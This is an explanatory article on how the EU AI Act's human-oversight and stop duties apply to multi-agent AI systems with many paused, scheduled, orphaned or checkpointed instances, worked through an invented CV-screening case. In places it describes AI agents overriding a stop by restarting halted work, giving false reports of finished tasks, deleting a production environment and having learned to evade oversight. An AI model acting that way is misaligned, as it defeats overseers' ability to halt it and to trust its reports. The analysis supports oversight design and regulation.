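# Legal duties to stop AI systems that have many dormant agent instances

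## Dormant agent instances and the duty to be able to stop them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, sending messages, changing records or starting other agents. It works over many steps, often with no person watching. A stop function is a control that lets a person interrupt such a system, and laws such as the EU AI Act require some AI systems to have one. Stopping a single program on a single machine is simple, because the program no longer runs once someone presses stop.

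Agent systems fit that picture badly. One system can consist of hundreds of agents, and most of them may not be running at a given moment. Some are waiting for a person's approval or a set time, and others exist only as saved data from which they can resume later. It is therefore unclear whether pressing stop must halt only the agents running at that moment or also those that could start later.

### Models, agent programs and instances

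A language model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program that has to surround it, which engineers call a harness and which can more plainly be called an agent program. This program sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in the reply, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the work is done. The agent program and the systems connected to it hold the task, the record of earlier steps, the permissions and the timers, so a stop button acts on the agent program rather than the model. Most users could not switch off the model because it also serves other customers, and even if they could, the saved task would still be there when the model came back.

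An agent instance is one run of an agent, with its own task, saved state and permissions. A dormant instance is not executing now but keeps the state, permissions or trigger from which it can resume. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines an instance as a running agent with its own context, and notes that one specification can run as many instances, each behaving as a distinct entity. "Running" is too narrow for deciding what must be stopped, because a paused run still has its task, its history and usually its permissions.

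Instances can start other instances. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do the parts. A script can also do this. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code, describes a system in which the model writes the script and ordinary software runs it. A single run involves dozens to hundreds of agents, with a limit of 1,000, and by default no more than 16 work at once.

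Systems of this size are still used mostly for software work. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another, except in coding tools.

An agent identity is the lasting record under which an organisation registers agent instances and gives them permissions. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for managing these records, it is the main account an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. One identity can cover any number of instances, and many can run under it at the same time. Microsoft tells customers not to create a new identity for each copy of an agent, because running more copies is "a runtime concern, not an identity concern". Where a company would otherwise need a new identity for every meeting or document, Microsoft recommends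 a shared one, with session identifiers inside the application to tell the runs apart.

That is sensible advice for running a directory, but an administrator may then find one directory entry for 150 paused instances. A name does not single out an instance either. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes a case in which someone copies an agent's files to two servers, and both copies then carry the same identifier.

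*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates an agent's identity from its instance, so that the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority or breaking its audit trail. This separation is useful, but it also makes the agent harder to remove, because ending the instance leaves the identity and its permissions in place.

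### The life of an instance

Developers have no common list of the states an instance can be in. *L3M* (2026), a design for a verifiable agent program, uses the states running, asleep and done. Sharma and Shah list ten lifecycle operations, from creation to final cleanup. The same word can also have different meanings. In the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting what agents are doing, "idle" means that no work is in progress. In *Session operations*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, a session can be idle while a workflow run is still open, and a session that has finished its work also goes idle.

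The stages below combine these vocabularies. In the table, a credential is a key or token that other systems accept as proof of permission.

| Stage | What persists | What could set it going |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Its task, its permissions, a link to whatever started it | It is about to run |
| Running | Working context, live credentials, tool calls in progress | It is executing already |
| Paused for approval | Saved state, the open request, usually credentials | The approver's answer |
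| Waiting on a timer or event | Its task, credentials, the timer or subscription | The clock, or a message from another system |
| Saved as a checkpoint | A copy of its state in a file or database | Anyone, or any program, able to load the copy |
| Resumed | The earlier state, with old or renewed permissions | It is executing again |
| Orphaned | Whatever it held before, without a supervisor | The same triggers as before |
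| Retired | Records and logs | Nothing, if the retirement was complete |

The pause for approval is the most orderly kind of dormancy. LangChain's *Interrupts*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangGraph, describes how it works. When an agent reaches a step that needs a person's decision, the framework suspends execution, writes the exact state to storage as a checkpoint, passes the question to the application and then "waits indefinitely". The checkpoint is stored under a label called a thread ID. When an answer arrives under the same ID, the framework loads the state and continues. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes the same suspend, save and resume pattern across current agent frameworks.

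If nobody gives the approval, the instance keeps waiting. When it resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code sent an email, it sends the email again unless the developer has guarded against this.

Joshi lists several triggers that start work with nobody there to answer a question: schedules, bots, other agents, the agent program's own reminders, and webhooks (automatic messages from another online service). Other triggers are less obvious. When a Claude Code run hits the customer's usage limit, it can pause and then continue by itself shortly after the limit resets, if the reset comes within 24 hours and some other conditions hold. In the hosted product, work also pauses when a session reaches its spending cap. Raising or removing the cap resumes it automatically, so a person who edits a budget can restart an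 agent unintentionally.

A checkpoint outlives the program that wrote it, and people can copy it. If two servers load the same checkpoint, they produce two instances with the same history, and *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* adds that only one of them holds the authority if somebody coordinates the two. Joshi also describes a crash marker that survives a deliberate stop, so that when the agent program restarts, it treats the halted work as crashed work and continues it. He believes this happens but has not confirmed it with a test.

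A resumed instance may also act on permission that is out of date. Reid and colleagues include among their catalogued failures agents that make binding commitments beyond their current authority, often because the system checked that authority only when the work began. A longer dormant period leaves more time for circumstances to change before the instance acts.

An orphaned instance continues, or can resume, after whatever started it has ended. In Reid and colleagues' typical case, somebody terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep running, "invisible and ungoverned". What remains may not be an agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists objects that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority after its process has ended, including credentials passed to others, queued messages, timers, scheduled commands, webhooks, reservations and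 retry records. For example, a message that another company's queue has accepted will take effect even if the sender no longer exists.

Retirement should remove all of this, which takes more than one step. In *L3M*, retiring an agent removes its working body and its grants of authority, so that nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has children, the system retires the whole family, starting with the deepest descendant. A separate operation removes the agent's memory later. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), an earlier paper by Sharma and Shah, proposes that termination should cancel tool requests in progress, revoke tokens, close sessions and write a final audit record. If a tool request cannot be cancelled, the system should record how somebody will remedy its effect.

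### Four acts that go by the name of stopping

An interrupt only halts current execution, so it has no direct effect on a dormant instance. It also may not stop everything a running instance has started. For example, interrupting one of Anthropic's hosted sessions does not end a workflow run that the session has open. The operator has to message the agent to ask it to stop its runs, or wait for them to finish.

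Suspending an instance stops it temporarily and keeps its state so that someone can resume it. It is the least drastic of the four acts and the only one that creates dormant instances on purpose. Claude Code has separate keys for pausing and stopping a run, but a stopped run can also be restarted if the user asks in the same session. Agents that had finished generally return their saved results, while those cut off midway start over. The *Agent Status Protocol* defines "paused" as suspended by an operator and closed to new work, but does not specify what happens to work the agent had already accepted.

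Revoking an instance's permissions makes the systems it would use refuse its credentials, without changing the instance itself. This works on both running and dormant instances, and nobody has to find them first. Microsoft lets an administrator disable a single agent identity, which blocks authentication for every instance that depends on it, including any the administrator wanted to keep. As Zhu and Wang note, a revoked token no longer works, but credentials derived from it earlier may still work, and operations that another system accepted before the revocation may still go ahead. They use "quiescence" for the stricter condition in which the withdrawn authority can cause no further action, even through queued work. Permission to start work is also separate from permission to continue it. For example, when a company turns off Claude Code's workflows for all its staff, a run already in progress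 continues.

Decommissioning an instance means retiring it permanently, so that nothing it left behind can act or resume. Deleting the instance does not always achieve this. For example, Anthropic lets customers archive or delete a hosted session. Archiving keeps the session's history and blocks new input. Deletion destroys the session's record and its sandbox, the isolated workspace in which it ran, but leaves memory stores, vaults and the agent's definition in place because they are separate resources. Someone can use them to start a new session the same day.

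### An invented example: 200 instances that screen CVs

The following case is invented. An employer uses an agent system to sort job applications. At two o'clock on a weekday afternoon the system has 200 instances:

- 1 orchestrator, which is running
- 20 sub-agents that are reading and scoring CVs
- 150 sub-agents that have paused until a recruiter approves their recommendation
- 25 sub-agents with wake-up timers, set for example to remind applicants about missing documents
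- 4 instances that an outside assessment firm runs on its own computers

A recruiter notices that the system is marking down everyone with a career break, and presses stop.

A button that only interrupts will halt 21 instances but not the 175 dormant ones, which are doing nothing it could interrupt. If a colleague works through the approval list the next morning, each click will wake an instance that carries a score from the faulty run. The 25 timers will still go off when they are due. The assessment firm's four instances will also continue unless somebody has built a way to pass the stop command on to them.

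Suspension would work better if it blocked resuming as well as executing, since a late approval or an expired timer would then have no effect. It would also increase the employer's dormant instances from 175 to 196, all on hold until someone lifted the suspension.

Suppose instead that the button disables an identity. If all 195 of the employer's sub-agents share one identity, a single command cuts them all off, which also stops the harmless reminders to applicants. A rejection letter already in the mail queue may still go out. The employer can bar the assessment firm's instances from its applicant files, but it cannot withdraw permissions that the firm granted. Decommissioning everything would be the surest way to prevent a restart, but it is probably far more than a recruiter with a passing doubt intended. If done carelessly, it would also destroy saved state that someone could use to find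 out why the system marked those applicants down.

There are four views about which of these outcomes a legal stop duty requires. The first is that the AI Act already covers every instance in the system, dormant or not. The second is that the Act does not cover paused agents or agents that other agents started. The third is that the law does not settle who must be able to stop what, which matters most for the four instances at the assessment firm. The fourth is that the law should require cutting off permissions instead of stopping each instance, so that an instance that wakes can do nothing.

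## The view that the EU AI Act already covers every instance

On the first view, the AI Act needs no new rule for dormant agents. The Act requires a high-risk AI system to have a stop function. A system of 200 agent instances is still one AI system, so a stop function that reaches only 21 of them does not meet the requirement. This argument rests mostly on the wording of the Act. The European Commission, which issues guidance on the Act and enforces parts of it, has endorsed some steps in the argument but not the conclusion.

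### What the Commission has said about agents

The Act has no legal category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of the European Commission's online help desk, says the Act's definitions of AI systems and models "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, and usually has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules for both therefore apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and the page does not deal with stopping, pausing or sub-agents.

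In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) also find that an agent satisfies every element of the definition of an AI system. They think legislators left the word "agent" out on purpose, so that nobody would have to rewrite the definition each time developers changed how they build these systems.

So the Act applies to agents, but that leaves open how many agents make up one system, and the reach of the stop duty depends on the answer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, come closest to giving one. Where several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats the whole configuration as a single AI system. Otherwise a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system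 into modules that each look harmless. The Commission extends this principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. It makes an exception for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the assessment of a case.

In comments published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Horion called this passage in the European Commission's draft guidelines a particularly helpful signal, given how common agentic systems are becoming. It is also the Commission's best support for the view that the Act covers every instance. However, the passage only concerns whether a system is classified as high-risk. In the general part of the draft, the Commission writes that the guidelines are not binding, that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,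 and that separate guidelines will deal with the requirements themselves.

A provider could therefore accept that 200 instances are one system for classification and still argue that the stop duty applies to something smaller. That would be odd, because classification is meant to determine which system has to meet the requirements. If the provider could define the system more narrowly once the requirements applied, the rule against splitting would achieve very little. This is an inference from the draft, and the Commission does not draw it there.

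The Commission's coming guidelines would be the natural place to settle the matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended Act, the guidelines are to cover the application of Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the articles on human oversight and on deployers. The Omnibus also added "Agentic AI", as an example of an emerging technology, to an annex that lists the kinds of AI system an inspection body can apply to assess. This addition confirms that agentic systems count as AI systems but adds nothing about stopping them.

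### The argument from the definition and the stop duty

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The definition depends on what the system was designed to do, so it still covers a system that is idle. The same reasoning seems to apply to an idle part of a system. The definition also doesn't limit a system to one process or one machine.

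Arguing that each sub-agent is an AI system in its own right would not help a provider much. A sub-agent that scores CVs does high-risk work, so it would need its own stop function if it were a separate system, and the larger system's stop function would have to reach it if it were not. To avoid both requirements, the provider would have to show that the sub-agent does separable work that is not high-risk.

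The stop duty is in Article 14, on human oversight. Its first paragraph requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". Supporters of this view can answer the objection that a paused instance is not in use by saying that the phrase refers to the system, not to each instance. An employer that screens applications all autumn is using its screening system all autumn, including at night when nothing may be executing, just as a burglar alarm is in use all night even if nobody breaks in. Article 3 does not define "use", so this argument relies on the word's ordinary meaning, which it fits.

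Article 14(3) of the Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that starts its own sub-agents and wakes them without asking anyone is more autonomous than one that waits for a prompt each time. Companies usually cite proportionality to argue for lighter duties, but here it means that the system's overseers should have stronger controls.

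The fourth paragraph requires a provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Suppose someone presses stop at two in the afternoon and a timer restarts part of the system at nine the next morning. It would be strange to say the system had come to a halt, since it was only between two actions. It would be stranger still to call its state safe if the part that restarts is the part that was going wrong.

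This is the strongest step in the argument, and the Commission has not endorsed it in its page on agents or in the draft classification guidelines. The Act does not define a safe state either. The paragraph also gives providers some room:

- The abilities it lists apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".
- It joins intervening and interrupting with "or", so a provider could argue that a way to intervene is enough.
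- Under the third paragraph, the provider can build a measure into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify a measure for the deployer to carry out.

The last of these probably helps the first view, because it makes the duty easier to meet. The provider could supply a written procedure rather than a single button that reaches everything. The deployer would interrupt what is running, block paused instances from resuming, cancel timers and check the result. An auditor could test this by pressing stop, then sending an approval, letting a timer expire and restarting the agent program. If any instance resumes before an authorised person lifts the stop, the procedure has failed.

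Recital 73 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) supports the same interpretation. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret its articles but do not create duties by themselves. Recital 73 states that people should be able to oversee high-risk systems and address their impacts over the system's lifecycle. It also states that, where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its human operator.

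A system's lifecycle is longer than the time it spends running, and the sentence about constraints fits some known problems with agents well. An orchestrator that detects a missing sub-agent and starts a replacement has overridden the stop. An agent program that treats deliberately halted work as crashed work and continues it has also overridden the stop. Joshi suspects this second behaviour but has not confirmed it.

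### Suspending, logging and recalling a system

Article 14 mostly concerns how providers design systems. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which may support the first view better than the stop button does. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and "suspend the use of that system".

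A suspension of use has to last. If a recruiter approves a paused recommendation the morning after the employer suspended the system, the employer is using the system again, whether or not the paused instance was "operating" overnight. A deployer that has only an interrupt button would struggle to comply, because the button leaves every dormant instance ready to continue. It might manage by telling staff not to approve anything, but that would not stop a timer from resuming an instance.

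A recruiter can press the stop button because a result looks odd, but the duty to suspend use applies only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk of the kind the Act describes. The Act also lets deployers organise their own staff and resources for oversight, so it does not prescribe how they suspend use.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events "over the lifetime of the system". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, the purposes of these logs include identifying situations in which the system may present a risk and helping the deployer to monitor its operation. A log that recorded only what instances did while executing would serve those purposes badly, because it would not show why an instance resumed or who approved it. It is reasonable to conclude that the system should also be able to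 record when instances pause and resume.

The Act less clearly requires a current list of dormant instances, because its logging duty covers events. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but an instance that waits indefinitely for an approval can still exist after the log of its creation has been deleted.

Recall is the closest measure in the Act to decommissioning. Article 3 defines it as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and does not directly affect instances a customer already has. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

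The EU AI Act's definition of recall gives an inspector a reason to ask about checkpoints that a provider missed, but it sets no fixed standard for deciding when a recall is complete. Recall seems to cover dormant instances, since the use of a system has not been disabled if 150 of them can still resume. However, the definition refers to a measure's aim rather than its result, so a provider that sincerely tried to disable a system and missed 30 checkpoints could still argue that it had carried out a recall.

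### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Such systems are either in regulated products, such as medical devices, or have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including recruitment, education, credit and policing. This excludes much of what agents do now, since most systems of many connected agents do software work. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents they list transparency rules and cybersecurity law instead. The agent systems with the most instances are therefore mostly outside the stop duty, however broadly a court interprets it.

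The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess systems were late.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules for AI that interacts with people or generates content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
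| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

High-risk systems already on the market or in service when the relevant duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that launched a CV-screening system in 2026 could keep running it beyond December 2027 without the stop function. Replacing the model or reorganising the sub-agents might end the exemption, depending on how much the design changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

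The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the Act covering products governed mainly by sector law. The Commission must add requirements reflecting the Act's high-risk rules, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Many companies will build their agent systems from general products, which makes it less obvious who has to provide the stop function. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. The guidelines also recognise that a customer that adapts a general product for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties, so an employer that turns an ordinary agent tool into a CV screener may be responsible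 for designing the stop function.

Supervision can be divided too. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers whose AI system runs on their own company's model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and the courts. National authorities still supervise customers outside that company. The AI Office could therefore judge whether an agent product's stop function is adequate while a national authority judges whether an employer suspended the same product properly. Unless they coordinate, they could disagree about what "the system" includes.

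### Duties on the underlying model

The Act also regulates the general-purpose model on which an agent system runs. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet explains that Chapter V applies to the model and Chapter III applies to the agent system if its use is high-risk. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model and the system can have different providers, each with its own duties.

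The heavier duties in Chapter V apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk from the most capable models that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model belongs in this group. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on incident reporting.

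The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance, requires its signatories to assess risks including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable. According to the Commission's page on agents, the code's risk management provisions take account of a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

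Under Article 93, the Commission may request a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding.

None of this is much use for stopping a particular set of dormant instances. Withdrawing a model would affect every customer that depends on it, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It would leave the instances' tasks, timers and credentials in place, and a developer could often continue by connecting the agent program to another model. Article 3 also defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve once thousands of people have downloaded its files. These duties matter for dangers that come from the model itself, but regulators would have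 to rely on the rules for systems to stop instances.

### The CV-screening system under this reading

The invented employer has 200 instances, and the recruiter has pressed stop because the system is marking down people with career breaks. Suppose the employer put the system into service after 2 December 2027. The system is almost certainly high-risk, and adding a human approval step does not change that. In its draft guidelines, the Commission classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, even though recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

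On any reading of Article 14, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the work of the 21 running instances or interrupt it. Bringing them to a safe state might require a little more than freezing them. For example, if a sub-agent has scored only half a batch of CVs, the system should not later pass that batch on as complete.

The 150 instances waiting for approval are a harder case. An employer could argue that they are already under human oversight, since none will act until a recruiter agrees. But the colleague who opens the approval list the next morning may not know that anyone pressed stop, and people tend to trust a score that a computer gives them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which includes the 150 recommendations.

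On the first view, the stop function should prevent these instances from resuming, or at least the system should mark their recommendations as coming from a stopped run. The Act's text supports the marking requirement more firmly, because it follows from the duties on output even if a court decides that a paused instance is not "in use". The employer's duty to suspend use supports preventing the instances from resuming. A system that penalises career breaks may well discriminate against women, which is a risk to fundamental rights, so the employer would probably have to suspend it and could not let colleagues keep working through the list.

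The 25 instances with timers are the clearest case for a broad stop duty, because they will restart without anyone deciding to restart them. The employer's best defence is that reminding applicants about missing documents is a separable, procedural task. That might work if a service unconnected to the scoring sent the reminders. Here the same system sends them, and an applicant who never receives one may end up with an incomplete application, so it would be difficult to show that the reminders have no influence on the outcome. If the employer cancels all 25 timers and does nothing else, however, some applicants will miss a deadline, so a safe state would presumably include someone sending the reminders by hand.

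This reading helps least with the four instances at the assessment firm. If their scores feed into the employer's decisions, the draft guidelines suggest treating both companies' agents as one system for classification. A provider of that combined system would then need a way to pass on a stop command. But the firm may have supplied its assessment tool as a separate high-risk system, with a stop function controlled by the firm's own staff. Article 14 would then be satisfied even though the recruiter could not stop anything at the firm. The employer would still have to stop relying on the firm's scores if it had reason to think they presented a risk, even if the instances producing them kept running.

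## The view that the EU AI Act leaves paused and spawned agents uncovered

Most critics accept that the AI Act applies to agents but object that legislators had a different kind of product in mind. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on tacit assumptions: a system has a clear boundary when a company deploys it, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and each duty belongs to a clearly identified party. An orchestrator that starts 195 sub-agents, leaves most of them paused and passes some work to another firm doesn't fit these assumptions well.

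The critics argue that the Act has five gaps. Supporters, who think the Act already covers every instance, have a reply to each, though some replies are much better than others.

### Whether a paused instance is "in use"

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. But Article 12 requires logging over the system's lifetime, and Article 15 requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout its lifecycle. A provider could argue from this difference in wording that legislators deliberately limited the oversight rule to the time a system is in use. The stop function would then have to work only on running agents, and an agent saved as a checkpoint in a database would not be in use until something loaded it.

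*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, comes close to this position, although it favours stronger oversight. It argues that the duty applies to agents action by action, because agents do harm one tool call at a time. The system should permit each consequential action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and record the reason. This would check a dormant instance when it woke and tried to act, but nobody would have to deal with the 150 paused instances in the invented CV-screening system before then.

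The supporters' reply, that "in use" refers to the whole system and not to each instance, is convincing for a system in daily use but less so when every instance is dormant. If an employer recruits graduates each autumn and leaves 150 instances paused until the following year, it is hard to argue that the system is in use in March. Supporters could still argue that the first approval in September puts the system back in use, so a working stop function has to exist by then. That would be enough if the function can block instances from resuming. If it can only interrupt them once they resume, it may act too late, because a resumed instance could send its email within seconds.

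*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, recommends that the Commission consider adding agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability to the Act's list of high-risk uses. One risk factor would be an agent's ability to start actions long after the original instruction, rather than only when prompted. An instance with a timer clearly has this ability. Expanding the list could bring some coding agents under the stop duty, but it would not settle what "in use" means for them.

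### Where one system ends

The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren welcomes this but points out that it does not cover separately controlled agents that cause harm together when no combination of them has such a purpose. As evidence that combinations can cause harm, the brief cites an experiment in which two models that were each safe alone produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. However, the experiment tested adversaries who combine models on purpose, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary business agents would cause harm by accident.

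The brief mostly sets aside systems that a single provider controls, so it largely leaves out the employer's own 196 instances. The four instances at the assessment firm, and any agents they call, are the harder case. For example, the four instances might send CVs written in Polish to a translation agent run by a third company. Translation is not a high-risk use, but a bad translation could lower an applicant's score. Under the draft guidelines, the translation agent might therefore be part of the high-risk system, unless its work counts as separable preparation. The translation company may not know that it is involved in recruitment.

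This combined system needs a provider, because the provider has to supply the stop function. None of the three companies could build a stop function that reaches every agent without help from the other two.

Supporters can point out that EU product law has long dealt with products that contain other companies' parts. Nannini and colleagues cite the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which the manufacturer of a final product must foresee the risks of software it builds in. But a manufacturer chooses its components before it sells the product, while an agent may find a translation service halfway through a task.

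The Act also requires providers to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems once they are on the market. Nugteren objects that each provider sees only its own side of the interaction and has no established way to share what it finds. Even full records may not be enough to identify the agent at fault. The brief cites a study in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. An overseer who cannot tell which agent is going wrong will probably have to stop all of them, so it matters a lot which agents that includes.

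### A safe state for half-finished work

The Act does not define "safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that two familiar controls, emergency kill switches and rollbacks, may not work on agents. Someone must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch, which is often impossible when agents work in new situations. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

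In their Tech Policy Press article *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) give the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. They object that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, also counts the meaning of "safe state" among the hard questions the Act leaves unanswered.

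Some of this criticism is misplaced. The problem with triggers affects only automatic stops. A recruiter who thinks the scores look odd can press a stop button even if nobody predicted the fault. Article 14(4)(e) also does not require rollback. A system that has sent a mistaken rejection email cannot unsend it, but it can still halt safely if the mistake will have no further consequences.

Half-finished work can make it unclear how to stop an agent safely, though. Suppose a sub-agent has invited an applicant to an interview and is about to book the room when someone presses stop. If it halts, the applicant will turn up to an interview that has no room. If it books the room, it is acting after a stop command. Neither option is obviously safe, and the better choice depends on whether the invitation was a result of the fault that prompted the stop.

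Nannini and colleagues describe control software that could help. When a person holds one of an agent's planned actions, the software suspends only the other actions that depend on it. Once the person has decided, the software checks those actions against current information before carrying them out. In the CV-screening system, it could hold every recommendation from the faulty run while still sending the reminders about missing documents.

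The method is meant to make oversight practical without blocking the whole chain of work, but it would also be a reasonable starting point for defining a safe state. However, it needs an accurate record of which actions depend on which, and that is hard to keep when agents plan their steps as they go. It would also create more paused instances, and each would need a check before it resumed.

### Who has to be able to stop the system

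An employer that turns a vendor's general agent platform into a CV screener can become the screener's provider under Article 25 of the Act. The employer may then have to supply the stop function, even though the vendor runs the servers, timers and message queues.

The Digital Omnibus only partly closed this gap. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must now give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access, including for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

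That exception gives vendors a reason to exclude high-risk uses thoroughly. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and a vendor that relies on one may have to supply a stop function itself. If the exclusion is clear and consistent, an employer that ignores it becomes the provider and gets no help from the vendor. The employer is mostly to blame for that, but a missing stop function would harm the applicants, who did nothing wrong.

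Article 25(4) separately requires a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must cover the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) does not mention stopping, checkpoints or timers. It also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, and some widely used agent frameworks are open source.

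Supporters can say that the paragraph covers stopping without naming it, because a provider cannot comply with Article 14 unless its suppliers help it stop the system. That seems legally right. In practice, though, a small employer would have to get a large vendor to add this help to its standard contract. If the contract only repeats the Act's wording, the two companies may not discover until an incident that each expected the other to cancel the timers.

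A more basic disagreement is over whether deployers must put complex oversight measures in place. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to design for oversight and to tell deployers what to do, but not as clearly requiring deployers to implement such measures. They accept that deployers have a general duty to follow the instructions for use, but doubt that it extends this far. Spain's AI supervisory agency disagrees, writing in its guide to human oversight that the provider must supply the measures and "the deployer must implement them" (AESIA, 2025).

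If deployers do not have to carry out a written stop procedure, a provider could formally comply by supplying one while the recruiter has only an interrupt button. AESIA's reading is more natural, because an employer that ignores the stop procedure in its instructions is hardly using the system as instructed. But AESIA's guide is not legally binding, and other countries' authorities could disagree.

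### Confirming that a system has stopped

The Act requires a deployer that suspends a risky system to send notices, and a provider that withdraws, disables or recalls a system to inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. It does not require anyone to confirm afterwards that the system has stopped running. An employer could send every notice on time and still have 30 checkpoints that can resume.

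Asking the agents whether they have stopped would not be enough. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked deployed agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise. An orchestrator's message that it has stopped its sub-agents could be wrong in the same way.

Nugteren describes a similar problem with reports of serious incidents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each provider reports from its own logs, so no single authority receives a complete account. An authority would have to combine three sets of records to find out whether a system spread over three companies had stopped.

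Supporters have a weaker answer to this gap than to the others. National authorities can demand documentation and source code, use some of their powers remotely and coordinate joint investigations across countries. An authority could use these powers to check whether a system had stopped, but it does not have to, and it would probably do so only after a complaint. Source code would show how a stop function is supposed to work, but not which checkpoints remain on an employer's servers. The logs required by Article 12 are more useful because an authority could use them to find an instance that resumed after the stop, though not one that is still waiting.

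### Oversight of agents whose behaviour changes

Nannini and colleagues add a reason to doubt stop functions that depend on an agent's cooperation. The language model inside an agent may have learned to evade oversight. Its training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training by trial and error may have rewarded evasion, even if nobody intended it to. The agent might then evade oversight even though its instructions clearly forbid it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that software outside the model, which the model cannot override, has to enforce oversight.

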